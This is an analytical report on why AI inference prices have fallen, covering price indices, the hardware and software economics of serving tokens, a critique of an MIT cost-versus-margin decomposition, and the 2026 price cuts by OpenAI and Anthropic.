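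The note defines the coefficient as visible output tokens divided by all output tokens, which seems upside down. If a model bills for 1,000 output tokens and shows the user 200, each visible token costs five times the list price, but the formula would multiply the price by 0.2. The mistake may be only in the note. If the OECD does calculate prices this way, reasoning models look too cheap, and their spread since late 2024 would make the index fall too fast.

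| Index | Period | Weights | Annual log rate | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | January 2025 to July 2026 | None | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | None | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.89 with other choices) | 1.67 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | February 2024 to October 2026 | Tokens | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| André and colleagues, all types of model | March 2023 to January 2025 | Assumed demand | 0.88 | 2.4 |
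| OECD update, language models | January 2024 to April 2026 | Assumed demand | About 0.7 | About 2 |

### When to use an index

A price index is the right tool for converting spending on AI into a quantity. If spending on inference doubles in a year, the quantity, adjusted for quality, grows 2.1-fold according to Zhu's matched-model index, 3.3-fold according to the main hedonic index, and nearly sevenfold according to the index from Zhang and colleagues. These differences are large enough to change an estimate of how much AI adds to economic growth.

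A hedonic index also partly accounts for capabilities that nobody could buy before, which a series for a fixed score leaves out. The regression estimates what a new capability would have cost by extending the relationship between price and quality among existing models. Extrapolating far beyond those models would be risky, but Zhu compares neighbouring months, whose models always overlap in at least 90% of their capability range.

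The lowest cost of reaching a fixed score is still the right measure for predicting when AI will do a particular job for less than a dollar, because it takes only one model that is good enough and cheap enough.

Even so, the choice between an average and a minimum doesn't fully explain why Zhu's rate is so far below tenfold. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability. For the median level of January 2025, that price fell 1.6-fold a year (0.46 in logs). For a level that only the top quarter of models had reached by then, it fell about 2.3-fold a year, with a range from 1.2- to 4.3-fold depending on the capability estimates. Neither level was new in January 2025, so the steepest price declines had probably already happened. These are also prices per token, from a period that includes the flat months of 2026.

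None of these indices is a safe basis for a forecast on its own. Zhu writes that a rate from such a short and uneven period "supports no forecast of later ones". Over three years, prices would fall about threefold at the lowest rate, 1.4-fold a year, and about 39-fold at the highest, 3.4-fold a year.

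## How hardware and software make a model cheaper to run

Past prices alone can't show whether the decline will continue. That depends partly on how AI companies have made their models cheaper to run, because they can repeat some of these improvements many times and others only once.

Most inference runs on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at the same time. The cost of a token depends on the price of a GPU and on how many tokens it produces:

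cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × price per hour / (3,600 × tokens per second)

If hardware costs $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost about $0.83. The cost of an answer is the cost per token times the number of tokens it needs. Both are costs to whoever runs the model, before any profit margin. Every improvement in this section lowers the price of the hardware, raises the number of tokens per second or reduces the number of tokens in an answer.

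### Why serving many users at once is cheaper

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out what limits the number of tokens per second. To produce a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations with each (a multiplication and an addition). For a small model on a single GPU, the time per token is

the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

N is the number of parameters, and p is the number of bytes each one uses. The memory delivers B bytes per second, and the GPU does C operations per second. The batch size, b, is the number of users the GPU serves at once.

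Only the second term grows with the batch, because the GPU fetches the parameters once and uses them for every user in the batch. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each. The GPU is NVIDIA's H100, which each second can fetch 3.3 trillion bytes and do about 10^15 operations. Erdil assumes it costs $2 an hour.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
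|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 206 | $2.69 |
| 10 | 206 | 2,060 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 206 | 20,600 | $0.027 |
| 303 | 206 | 62,500 | $0.009 |
| 1,000 | 62.5 | 62,500 | $0.009 |

The cost falls until the two terms are equal, at a batch size of pC/(2B), which is 303 here. Beyond that, adding users slows the service for everyone without lowering the cost further.

Real systems fall far short of this. The simple formula leaves out the text each user has already exchanged with the model, which the GPU has to store and fetch separately for each user. Large models also need several GPUs, which have to exchange results many times for every token. Erdil's full model includes both, and its estimate for Llama 3 70B is $0.70 per million output tokens, with 136 users sharing 13 GPUs. The arithmetic alone would cost $0.11, so the GPUs run at about a sixth of their capacity. Erdil expects them to reach at least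 half of capacity when processing input. That would make input about a third as expensive as output, the same ratio as in GPT-4o's launch prices.

Measured savings from batching are large, though smaller than the table suggests. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found that data-centre GPUs gave 11 to 20 times more correct answers per unit of energy with a batch of 64 than with single queries. In a test cited by *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a sixfold increase in simultaneous requests, from 8 to 48, cut the cost only 2.6-fold.

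Faster answers cost more because they require smaller batches. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip-benchmarking firm SemiAnalysis, gives an example from August 2026. Raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. At a fixed hourly price per GPU, each token would cost about 30 times as much.

Companies can use a gain in efficiency to offer faster answers instead of lower prices. To match what sellers of open-weight models were offering, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to customers rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it is generated. If that is right, list prices leave out a good part of the technical progress.

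### Doing less calculation for each token

The most direct way to save money is to use a smaller model, since the calculation per token is proportional to the number of parameters. Training a small model on more text can make up for much of the lost size. This makes training more expensive, but the developer pays for it only once and saves on every token afterwards.

Appenzeller's thousandfold price fall runs from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2 3B, which gets the same MMLU score. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Llama 3.2 3B has about 3.2 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Training computation is roughly six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens, so the smaller model took about half as much computation to train. It also needs only 1/55 as much computation for each token it produces.

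Saad-Falcon and colleagues found more recent gains on a mix of chat and reasoning questions. Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, uses about 13 billion parameters per token and succeeded on 23% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 49% a year later. In 2025, Qwen3-4B reached about 50% with half as many parameters as Llama. Its smaller size may not halve the cost of an answer, because Qwen3 models can write long reasoning first.

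Part of the improvement comes from distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's answers. These answers include the larger model's working, so the small model learns more from them than from ordinary text. DeepSeek reported a rare direct comparison when it released R1 in January 2025. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems after training on R1's answers, and 47.0% when it learned by trial and error instead. Developers can repeat the process whenever a better large model appears, but distilled models are brittle, so the real saving may be smaller than their scores suggest.

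A company can also send easy queries to small models and keep the large one for the rest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated this with 80 million queries and found that it cut costs by 74% if the system always chose the right model, and by 59% if it chose correctly 80% of the time.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Erdil estimates that on H100s it costs $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens per second, while Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, costs $1.31 at about half the speed.

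DeepSeek-V3 does less than a tenth of the calculation, so one might expect a bigger saving. The trouble is that different users need different experts. If a model uses one expert in every s, the share of experts that the GPUs have to fetch for a batch of b users is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

With s = 16, this is 6% for one user, 64% for 16 users and nearly 100% for 100 users. A large batch therefore keeps only the saving in arithmetic, not the saving in memory. To keep its GPUs equally busy, the company needs a batch up to s times larger, which favours companies with many customers.

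Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models made up much of the open-weight price-performance frontier for GPQA Diamond at moderate and high costs. At the lowest scores, models that use all their parameters were still cheaper. The comparison is only suggestive, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other improvements.

### Moving less data from memory

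When a GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory, a company can save money by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Many GPUs also calculate faster at lower precision. The H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. These are Erdil's estimates for Llama 3 70B:

| Bits per parameter | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 |
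| 8 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured energy savings of 3- to 3.5-fold for each step down in precision. They also found that a larger model at 4 bits outperforms a smaller one at higher precision. Since a parameter needs at least one bit, precision can be halved only twice more after 4 bits, and rounding the parameters that heavily would probably make the model worse.

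Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each pass through the large model. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all at once, which takes little longer than producing a single token. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. The rule for accepting tokens keeps the output probabilities the same as if the large model had written alone.

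If the large model accepts each token with probability α, and the small one drafts γ tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

Erdil found that in pairs of Llama models, the larger model accepts 70–90% of the tokens drafted by the smaller one. At an 80% acceptance rate, with five tokens per draft, each pass of the larger model produces an average of 3.4 tokens. If the smaller model takes a tenth as long per token, output is 2.2 times faster than with the larger model alone. Longer drafts help less and less because the average can never exceed 1/(1 − α), where α is the acceptance rate. At 80%, that limit is five tokens.

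The main benefit of speculative decoding is often speed. In Erdil's model, it raises the speed of the best set-up for Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost rises from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. But it can greatly reduce the cost of running a model at a fixed high speed. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports a benchmark in which a version of the technique cut the cost from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, at 150 tokens per second for each user. Without it, that speed is possible only with very small batches. The saving should be much smaller at ordinary speeds, where batches are already large.

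Neither technique shrinks the stored context, the processed form of everything the model has read and written in a session. The GPU has to fetch all of it on each pass through the model, although with speculative decoding one pass can produce several tokens. Batching doesn't reduce this fetching, because each user has a different context. The size of the context matters more as agents spread. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent tasks now dominate inference traffic. In the recorded coding sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for its agent benchmark, the median input is 140,000 tokens.

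Erdil works out the cost for Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context. With a context of 100,000 tokens and no speculative decoding, an H100 has to fetch 36 gigabytes for each token of output:

36 GB × 1,000,000 / (3,300 GB per second) = 10,900 seconds

That is about three hours of GPU time, or $6.06 per million output tokens, before any other costs. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the stored context to about 60 kilobytes per token, which brings the figure down to about $1, but using that context takes four times as much arithmetic. With this design, arithmetic can become the bottleneck at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

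Sparse attention reduces the cost further by fetching only the parts of the context that seem relevant. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, about 2% of a 100,000-token context. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released this model in September 2025, though a price cut is only indirect evidence of lower costs. Choosing the tokens also takes computation. SemiAnalysis describes a system for the GLM-5.1 model in which one of the eight GPUs does nothing but choose tokens during this step.

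Multiplying all these savings together would overstate the total saving, because each applies to only part of the cost. If fetching the context makes up 80% of the cost of a long task, compressing the context sixfold cuts the total cost only to a third (0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33), and eliminating the fetching cost entirely would cut it only to a fifth.

### Using fewer tokens

Unlike the other techniques, shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens a model needs rather than the cost of each token. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold in eight months. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Shorter answers also leave less stored context to fetch for later tokens.

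Part of the reason may be that models can now do more of their reasoning within a single token. Epoch AI suggests that this ability is growing exponentially but may require larger models, which cost more per token. That would offset some of the saving. There is also a limit to how few tokens a task can take, because an agent that needs to read ten files and run a program still has to write the commands, however little it reasons in between.

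### New chips

The average dollar that companies spend on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation, according to Epoch AI (90% interval: 36% to 66%). The unadjusted rate of 45% is better for comparison with token prices, which aren't adjusted for inflation either. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement.

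These figures come from chipmakers' specifications, and real gains can be much larger. By those specifications, Blackwell's GB300 offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 on each, at 8-bit precision, with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. An H100 costs a large owner $1.17 an hour, and a GB300 costs $2.31.

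| Tokens per second for each user | H100, cost per million tokens | GB300, cost per million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1.20 | $0.08 | 15 |
| 70 | $4.20 | $0.18 | 23 |
| 99 | $13.92 | $0.29 | 49 |

SemiAnalysis found that, with longer inputs, the slightly older GB200 outperformed the H100 by a factor of 7 at 54 tokens per second and a factor of 20 at 100 tokens per second.

The connections between chips explain much of the difference. At 8 bits, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two servers, and data moves between servers at about a ninth of the speed it moves within one. GB300s come in racks of 72, with fast links between all the chips. A model small enough to fit on a single chip would gain much less from the newer system.

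A comparison of two chips from the same generation supports this explanation. The B300 costs almost as much per hour as the GB300 but is linked in groups of only eight. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the two running DeepSeek V4 Pro at three speeds. At the lowest speed, the B300 cost four times as much per token ($0.037 against $0.009 per million tokens). At the highest, it cost less than the GB300, because so few users shared the system that the GB300's extra links were of little use.

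The ratios in the table may be somewhat too high. Some systems use separate groups of GPUs for processing input and generating output, and SemiAnalysis warns that it divides their throughput by the number of chips in one group rather than in both. This can make these systems look cheaper than they are.

NVIDIA's 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, costs $3.61 per chip per hour by SemiAnalysis's estimate, 56% more than the GB300, so it lowers the cost per token only if each chip produces over 56% more tokens per hour. It probably produces far more than that. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in an industry benchmark in November, it produced more than ten times as many tokens per watt as the previous generation on agent tasks. But this is the manufacturer's account, and electricity is only part of the cost. For its mid-2026 analysis of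 Rubin's cost per token, SemiAnalysis had to use early figures from the cloud company CoreWeave that it had not verified.

Any single figure for a chip also depends on how fast it serves each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Vera Rubin from the same benchmark. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user.

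### Better software for the same chips

New chips keep getting faster after they go on sale, as programmers learn to use them. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that the throughput of NVIDIA's B200 doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. In one of its tests, the older H200 gained nothing over the same period because it was already close to its theoretical peak. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone made the GB300 up to 2.7 times faster between two rounds of testing.

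Software gains can also come very quickly when the model is new. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that the cost of running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has fallen 56% on the B300 since early October 2026, and 40% on a rival AMD chip. Annualizing such a drop would be a mistake, since the H200's record suggests that gains level off once the software matures.

### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to measure the combined progress of models and chips, using hardware for personal computers and workstations. They divided each model's success rate by the average power it drew. For each year's best small model and chip, this ratio rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, which they attribute to a 3.1-fold gain from models multiplied by a 1.7-fold gain from hardware.

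The 3.1-fold gain is the rise in the success rate, from 23.2% to 71.3%, not a fall in the cost of a fixed capability. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so at most another 1.4-fold gain is possible on these questions. The 1.7-fold gain matches a drop in average power from about 293 to 171 watts. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, but the gain took two years, which makes it 1.8-fold a year.

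Power also leaves out how long an answer takes. The other measure, correct answers per unit of energy, includes time and rose 18-fold, with hardware contributing a factor of 5.9. It is closer to a measure of running cost, but it rises when answers become more accurate as well as when they use less energy.

### Which gains companies can repeat

| Improvement | Can companies repeat it? |
|---|---|
| New chips | Yes, with each generation |
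| Software for a given chip | Yes, but only when a new chip or model arrives |
| Better training of small models, including distillation | Yes, until the model is too small for the job |
| Shorter reasoning | Yes, until only the necessary steps are left |
| Mixture of experts | Partly, by using a smaller share of the parameters, which requires larger batches |
| Compressed context and sparse attention | Partly, until other costs dominate |
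| Lower precision | Once, with at most two halvings left after 4 bits |
| Speculative decoding | Once, with small gains from better drafts |
| Larger batches | Once, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck |

One-time gains can make up much of a measured trend. By Erdil's estimates, going from 16-bit to 4-bit precision cuts costs by a factor of three. Spread over three years, this lowers costs by a factor of 1.44 each year, about as much as improvements in chips do. Once every company has made the change, it no longer adds to the decline.

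### How small a capable agent can be

Smaller models account for some of the largest savings. But Epoch AI thinks a strong general agent probably needs a minimum number of parameters, however well its developer distils it, and nobody has established what that minimum is.

In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, success on single questions fell gradually as models got smaller. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 71% of them, Qwen3-14B on 60%, Qwen3-8B on 57.5% and Qwen3-4B on 50%. Small models did worst on technical subjects. At least one of them got the question right only 60% of the time in architecture and engineering, compared with over 93% in creative fields and the humanities. Progress since 2023 has also been slower on the hardest reasoning problems.

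Agents probably need larger models than these results suggest, because mistakes accumulate over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time, while one at 95% does so only 8% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their errors, which should narrow the gap, but a modest loss of quality still matters far more in a long task than in a single answer.

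The open-weight models in SemiAnalysis's agent tests are all large. Even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap one, has 552 billion parameters. Agents may not need so many, since developers may not have tried hard to build smaller models. These are also mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that each expert also has a minimum useful size, which would limit how small that share can get.

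The minimum size would limit how far the cost of a token could fall on any given chip. On an H100 at $2 an hour and 70% of its peak speed, the 16-bit arithmetic for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token costs about half a cent per million tokens. If a capable agent needs 30 billion, the arithmetic costs about 5 cents. Lower precision or better chips would reduce both figures, but training small models further would not.

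## Separating lower costs from thinner profit margins

A seller can cut its price because the model has become cheaper to run or because the seller is willing to accept a thinner profit margin. The difference matters for projections because engineers may keep finding savings for years, while a seller can give up its margin only once. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the decline up to late 2025 to lower costs. The 2026 price war looks different because its largest cut was so big and sudden that lower costs alone probably don't explain it.

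Suppose a seller spends $2 to produce a million tokens and charges $10. A year later it spends $1 and charges $2.50. The price has fallen fourfold. The cost fell twofold, and the markup (the price divided by the cost) fell from 5 to 2.5, which is another twofold. In general:

price reduction = cost reduction × markup reduction

Outsiders can see the price but not the cost, so they need something to stand in for the cost.

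### The MIT decomposition

Gundlach and colleagues use the prices of open-weight models to estimate how fast costs are falling, because competition between hosts should keep those prices close to the cost of running the models. If prices across all models fall faster than open-weight prices, the difference should come from shrinking margins on proprietary models.

They then divide the open-weight rate by the yearly improvement in hardware and treat the result as algorithmic progress. That category includes every other way of lowering the cost, from distillation to better serving software.

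For the models on the GPQA Diamond price-performance frontier, the steps are:

competition: 5.315 / 4.602 = 1.16

hardware: 1 / 0.7 = 1.43

algorithms: 4.602 / 1.43 = 3.2

Multiplying the three factors gives the total decline of 5.3-fold a year. The table shows this calculation alongside the same one for AIME, with each factor's share of the total log decline.

| | GPQA Diamond | Share | AIME | Share |
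|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.16 | 9% | 2.49 | 37% |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 21% | 1.43 | 15% |
| Algorithms | 3.22 | 70% | 3.28 | 48% |
| Total | 5.3 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% |

The algorithm factors are nearly identical because open-weight costs fell at almost the same rate on both tests. Competition therefore has to account for the whole difference between 5.3 and 11.7, which is odd. A seller charges the same price per token for a chemistry question as for a geometry problem, so its markup should shrink equally fast on both. The two frontiers contain different models, which could explain some of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that the competition factor reflects more than competition.

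Chance is one possible explanation. If the errors in the two rates were independent, the 90% interval for the competition factor would run from about 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.8 to 8 on AIME. The true intervals are probably narrower because the samples share many models, but these figures are still weak evidence that margins changed.

There is also a bias in the other direction. The paper describes the competition factor as the rate for proprietary models divided by the rate for open-weight ones, but its tables give only a combined rate for both. If proprietary prices fell faster, including open-weight models lowers the combined rate and understates the effect of competition.

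The result also depends on using only frontier models. When every model in the sample is included, GPQA Diamond costs fell 3.8-fold a year overall and 1.2-fold for open-weight models. The competition factor is then 3.1 and the algorithm factor is 0.85, which would implausibly mean that algorithms made a given score about 18% more expensive each year. The full sample contains many open-weight models that were poor value when they came out, so their prices are a poor guide to the lowest cost that the technology allowed.

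### A mistake in the hardware factor

The hardware factor comes from an Epoch AI analysis, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). At that rate, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much performance after a year, so the cost of a fixed amount of performance falls 23%, to 1/1.3 of what it was. Gundlach and colleagues instead write that costs fell by 30% a year, so they divide by 1/0.7, or 1.43. That would require performance per dollar to rise 43% a year.

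Correcting the mistake doesn't change the total or the competition factor. It only moves some of the decline from hardware to algorithms:

| Hardware estimate | Hardware factor | Algorithms, GPQA Diamond | Algorithms, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.43 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Rahman's figure, used correctly | 1.30 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI's newer trend, 2023 to 2025 | 1.45 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Chips bought in 2025 compared with 2024 | 1.91 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

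The paper's headline figure of "around 3×" a year should have been about 3.5×, given its own source. But the wrong factor it used happens to be very close to Epoch AI's newer estimate of 45% a year before inflation. That estimate covers most of the same period as the MIT price data, so the published figure may be more accurate than the corrected one.

The bottom row matters because the MIT data start just before buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Epoch AI finds that chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. But companies keep serving models on their old chips, so the average chip in use improved more slowly than the average chip sold. The factor of 1.91 is therefore probably too high.

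All of these factors rely on the performance that chipmakers specify. NVIDIA's newer systems have beaten older ones on inference by far more than their specifications suggest, and the decomposition assigns that extra gain to algorithms. The algorithm factor is whatever remains after accounting for the other two, so it includes the errors in both.

### Whether open-weight prices follow costs

The method can work even when prices are well above or below costs, as long as the percentage gap stays constant. If hosts of open-weight models always charge 20% less than their costs, their prices still fall at the same rate as their costs. But changes in their margins distort the result. A host that goes from charging 20% above cost to 20% below it cuts its price by a factor of 1.5 (1.2/0.8) without reducing its costs, and the decomposition would attribute this cut to better technology.

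Some current price changes have nothing to do with technology. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists LongCat-2.0 at $0.75 per million input tokens, with a limited-time offer of $0.30. DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1 Flash at peak hours as at other times. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies are fighting their own price war. The MIT data exclude prices of zero but not promotional prices of a few cents. Because the data end in November 2025, the 2026 examples show only that the problem can arise.

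Open-weight models also trail the best proprietary ones, by a few months to a year according to an estimate that the MIT paper cites. A constant lag doesn't distort the result, for the same reason that a constant discount doesn't. But if proprietary developers pull further ahead in some skill, such as competition mathematics, their cost of reaching a given score falls faster than the cost with open-weight models. The method then counts the difference as a loss of profit margin, although it comes from better technology. The same error occurs if proprietary developers find cheaper ways to run their models and keep them secret.

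This could explain some of the odd AIME result. Reasoning training raised mathematics scores especially quickly, and proprietary developers had it first. If so, part of the 2.49 should be attributed to algorithms. The GPQA Diamond decomposition is more believable because it doesn't imply that sellers cut their margins at a rate not seen on the other benchmark.

### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, on June 26 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. Woolf tracks these prices and Anthropic's over the next three months. The table lists the main changes, along with Anthropic's latest model.

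| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | 80% below its launch price |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $0.40 | 20–33% below its launch price, for three months |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | 20–60% below Opus 5 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | 50% below GPT-5.6 Sol |
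| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | 50–58% below GPT-5.6 Luna |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | Cached input 50% below GPT-6 Sol |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | 20% below Fable 5.1 |

On the three-to-one blend, the price of OpenAI's small model went from $2.25 to $0.20 in 88 days, an 11-fold fall. The price of the Sol line went from $11.25 to $4, or 2.8-fold. At the MIT rate for open-weight models, 4.6-fold a year, costs fall only about 1.4-fold in 88 days. (The comparison is rough, because the MIT rate is for a fixed score and the GPT-6 models are better than the ones they replaced.)

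Some prices are scheduled to rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reports that Google scheduled Gemini 4 Argon's introductory price to end on December 1, when it would rise to $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5. Franzen's list also shows the prices of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash doubling on January 1, 2027. Companies offer temporary low prices like these by accepting thinner margins, so a trend line that includes them will be too steep.

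### How much cheaper serving can explain

OpenAI attributed the July cut to efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the lower prices as savings passed on to customers. It gives two figures. Rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips helped to cut serving costs by 20%, and improving the small model used for speculative decoding raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. If both gains apply in full to the same model, they multiply:

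0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70

This 30% saving is enough to cover the 20% price cut that OpenAI made on the same day to GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, but not nearly enough to cover Luna's 80% cut. In *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), OpenAI also says that spreading requests better across its hardware "dramatically reduced" costs, but it gives no figure.

The dates make the efficiency explanation harder to accept. That engineering account came out on July 29 and described Luna as costing 80% less than Sol. The next day Luna cost 96% less, though the engineering can't have changed much overnight. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, but this one came after three weeks. OpenAI must have known about most of its savings when it set the original price.

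The savings and the price cuts also went to different models. The 15% gain came from work on Sol's draft model, but Sol's price didn't change in July. Instead, OpenAI offered Sol customers a faster service at double the price. When it cut Sol's price in August, it promised the lower price for only three months, a limit that a permanent saving wouldn't explain.

Pressure from rivals explains the timing better. Axios names cheaper Chinese open-weight models as one source of that pressure. DeepSeek had released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, a small fraction of Luna's launch price. Woolf points to a chart OpenAI published with the July cut, which plots each model's quality against its cost per task. At its old price, Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart.

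The July cut also gives a minimum for Luna's earlier margin, provided the new price still covers the cost of serving. In that case, the cost is now at most 20% of the old price. Allowing for a 30% saving since the launch, the original cost was at most 29% of the old price (0.20/0.70). So either OpenAI had been keeping at least 71 cents of every dollar customers paid at Luna's list price, before training and other expenses, or it now sells the model at a loss. Larger savings than the two OpenAI quantified would weaken this conclusion, but only very large ones would overturn it.

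A single pricing decision can account for most of a measured price decline. OpenAI reported that Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. But OpenAI had just cut all three of Luna's token prices fivefold. At the previous day's prices, Luna would have cost about 30% as much as the earlier models, a 3.3-fold fall.

Anthropic has a better case for attributing its September price cut to lower costs. Its announcement, as quoted by Woolf, said that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve" than Opus 5, and the company cut input and output prices by a modest 20%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the total saving on typical work at 40%. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (Franzen, 2026) explains this partly by the model using fewer tokens to finish a task, which lowers costs for the seller as well as the buyer.

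Much of the rest comes from cached input, whose price fell 60%. The agent job priced earlier, with 10 million cached tokens and 0.1 million each of new input and output, would cost $8.00 with Opus 5 and $4.40 with Opus 5.5, or 45% less, even if it used the same number of tokens.

Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.1 had gone on sale three weeks earlier at $10 and $50, so the price of roughly that capability fell 2.5-fold even though Anthropic didn't cut Fable's price. No open-weight host sells either model, so the price of an open-weight stand-in can't show how much of the drop came from lower costs. But a developer's costs do fall when a model that needs less computation can do the same work, and OpenAI's account of Luna's July price cut doesn't mention this kind of saving.

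The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna 90 minutes after Anthropic's Opus 5.5. OpenAI credited better inference and caching for the lower prices, and a spokesperson told Franzen that they were permanent. OpenAI can't have built the models in response to Anthropic's launch, but it could have set the prices at the last minute. GPT-6 Sol costs the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for input, output and cached input. A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol halved the cached input price to 5% of the regular input price, the same ratio as Opus 5.5. Prices based only on costs would be unlikely to match a rival's so closely.

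A single price cut can reflect both lower costs and competition. A seller whose costs fall steadily has little reason to lower its price until a rival does, and then it may pass on several months of savings in a day. Sellers also have considerable discretion over prices. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at an introductory price that it planned to raise, then made that price permanent on August 10, eleven days after OpenAI's cut. The size of a price cut over a few weeks is therefore a poor measure of how fast costs are falling. Comparing prices over several years is safer because the delays matter less.

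### What businesses paid

List prices don't show which models customers chose. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, calculates the average price that American businesses pay per million tokens. That average fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, according to Roytburg. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of roughly 2.9 per year.

In *The AI boom has a new complication*, Phillips (2026) gives Ramp's figures for October, when the price was 48% below its peak, and an index from the data company Silicon Data. Ramp's index here covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Silicon Data's index also captures customers moving to cheap open-weight models, which may be why it started higher and fell further in less time.

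| Index | Period in 2026 | Price per million tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Late February to October | $1.22 to about $0.63 | 48% |
| Silicon Data | Late May to October | $2.07 to about $0.95 | 54% |

(The two reports give different peaks for Ramp's series, $1.15 and $1.22, perhaps because one uses monthly averages.)

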